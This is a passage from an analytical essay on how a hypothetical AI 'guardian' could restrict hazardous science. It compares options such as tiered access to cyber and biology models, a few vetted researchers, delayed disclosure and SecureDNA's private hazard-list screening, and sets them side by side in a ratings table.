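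Tasks are easier to separate in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the public version of that model could look for software flaws but not write attacks that exploited them. OpenAI at first gave more vetted users access than Anthropic did. In April 2026, it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions, to users who passed its highest level of verification. Only about 40 organizations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI began a limited preview of a successor in May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

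OpenAI also has levels of access for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers the company's main models to vetted organizations and directs those that need more to a separate model, GPT-Rosalind. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things, before loosening its safeguards for that institution.

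Some restricted abilities also reach people inside finished products. Claude Security uses a Mythos model to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the fastest way to reach the teams protecting hospitals and utilities is to build such models into the tools they already use. This resembles product-only release, except that customers can read each repair and see why it works.

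The companies have also met problems a guardian would face. Rivals use thousands of fake accounts to collect a model's answers and train their own models on them, and Anthropic has changed its service to hinder this. Customers can also lose access through no fault of their own. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it for some American organizations after the government lifted export controls.

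### How many researchers could learn the science?

Vetted users of Mythos can work with the model but cannot copy it. A guardian could go further and teach the closed science to a few trusted researchers. These researchers could notice uses and mistakes that the guardian had missed, and could help people recover if it failed.

The risk grows with the number of researchers. If they leaked secrets at the rate implied by the known spies at Los Alamos, about 0.00024 leaks per person per year, 500 researchers would have roughly an 11 per cent chance of a leak each year. If one leak in 100 led to a catastrophe, the expected loss would be about 110 units a year, twice the 55 that people would gain even if the researchers recovered every lost benefit and ended all dependence. With 50 researchers, the expected loss would be about 12 units a year, so they might be worthwhile if they recovered a quarter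 of the 55.

A guardian could reasonably let thousands of vetted people use a service but teach the theory to only a few dozen. It would also have to choose these people fairly. A rule favoring large, well-secured institutions would be safer but would leave out small clinics that know their patients' needs best.

### Waiting for the defenses

The guardian could instead keep a field closed only until people can defend themselves, as software companies do when they fix a flaw before describing it. Clancy illustrates the reason for such a delay with a hypothetical case in which a philanthropist speeds up science, and terrorists get a new bioweapon some years before AI would have produced a defense against it. Many people die who would have lived if the defense had been discovered first.

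OpenAI is trying to influence that order. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company says frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" defenders, and offers advanced biology capabilities to vetted developers and government partners building defenses.

Opening the field would become the best choice in the invented example once defenses prevented about 94 per cent of catastrophes, assuming they reduced the risk in every arrangement by the same proportion. The defenses would have to be in use by then, since a vaccine that exists only in the guardian's laboratory protects nobody.

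A fixed date would be a poor way to decide when to publish, because the defenses might not be ready by then. Waiting until they are ready is safer, but people would need a way to check whether they were, or the guardian could postpone publication forever. Where attackers have a lasting advantage, the defenses might never be good enough, and the research would stay secret permanently.

### A list of hazards that nobody can read

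A guardian could also leave most of a field open and hide only a list of its most dangerous parts. Companies that make DNA to order already check for sequences from dangerous pathogens, but a published list of new threats would tell attackers what to look for. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that can check orders against a list without revealing the list. It also keeps the orders private, since they may contain trade secrets.

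In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The DNA company cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and turns each into a number, *x*. It picks a random number *β* and sends *x*^*β* to a key server.
2. The key server raises this to a secret power *k* and returns *x*^(*βk*). It cannot tell what *x* was.
3. The company undoes its own step by taking the *β*th root, which leaves *x*^*k*.
4. A separate database holds *h*^*k* for every hazardous piece *h*. If *x*^*k* matches one of these, the company refuses the order.

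The database never receives a readable sequence, either from the customer or from the list. The encoding needs a secret key, because otherwise someone could encode every known virus and compare the results. The key server limits how fast anyone can try this. To protect the key *k*, the system splits it among several servers by Shamir's method, so that any three of five, for example, can answer a request. The servers regularly change their shares, so a thief would have to break into three of them at almost the same time.

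According to Baum and colleagues, "by design, no one" knows the full list. A scientist who spotted a new threat could add it without telling the people who run the database or the other scientists who contribute to it. This was only a possibility when they wrote, because every hazard on the list was already public.

In a test on 67 million base pairs of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers, the system would have refused 0.41 per cent of the sequences. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. Laboratories with permission to study a dangerous virus could still order its DNA by attaching a digital certificate from their biosafety officer.

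In the invented example, suppose screening kept 99 per cent of an open field's benefit and made nobody dependent on the guardian. It would beat product-only release if it prevented about 92 per cent of the catastrophes expected in an open field. A guardian that enforced screening at every DNA company and on every machine might achieve this for a while. Baum and colleagues say that some machines can bypass the system today and progress in designing new proteins will gradually make screening less effective.

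A refused order, like a stopped experiment, would hint at what the guardian was hiding. Adding harmless decoys to the list would make refusals less revealing but would block some harmless orders.

### The arrangements compared

The ratings below are judgments and will vary by field. "Dependence" refers only to relying on the guardian for supplies or answers, because people would rely on it for policing in every case.

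| Arrangement | Benefit | Leakage | Understanding | Dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | None | Lowest | None | None |
| Products only | High for finished goods, low for theory | Low, but grows with each product | Very little | High |
| Access as a service | Somewhat higher, since people can use some tools | Low if the guardian limits questions | Little | Highest |
| A few vetted researchers | Higher still | Grows with their number | Good, but for very few | Somewhat lower |
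| Disclosure after defenses | Full, but late | Low until publication | Full, but late | High until publication |
| Partial explanation | Slightly higher than products alone | Slightly higher | Some | Slightly lower |
| Screening with a hidden list | Nearly full | Low for the list, while the science is public | Nearly full | Low |
| Open research | Full | Complete | Full | None |

A guardian could treat parts of a field differently. In biology, it might leave ordinary genetics open while screening DNA orders, design drugs for individual patients as a service, and keep secret the theory of how viruses spread until vaccines could stop any new virus.

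The guardian could also switch between arrangements, but it can't undo every switch. It can shut down a service overnight, but vetted researchers who have learned the theory will still know it. If the guardian doesn't know how dangerous a field is, it should start with an arrangement it can reverse, even if a more open one looks slightly better on its current estimates.
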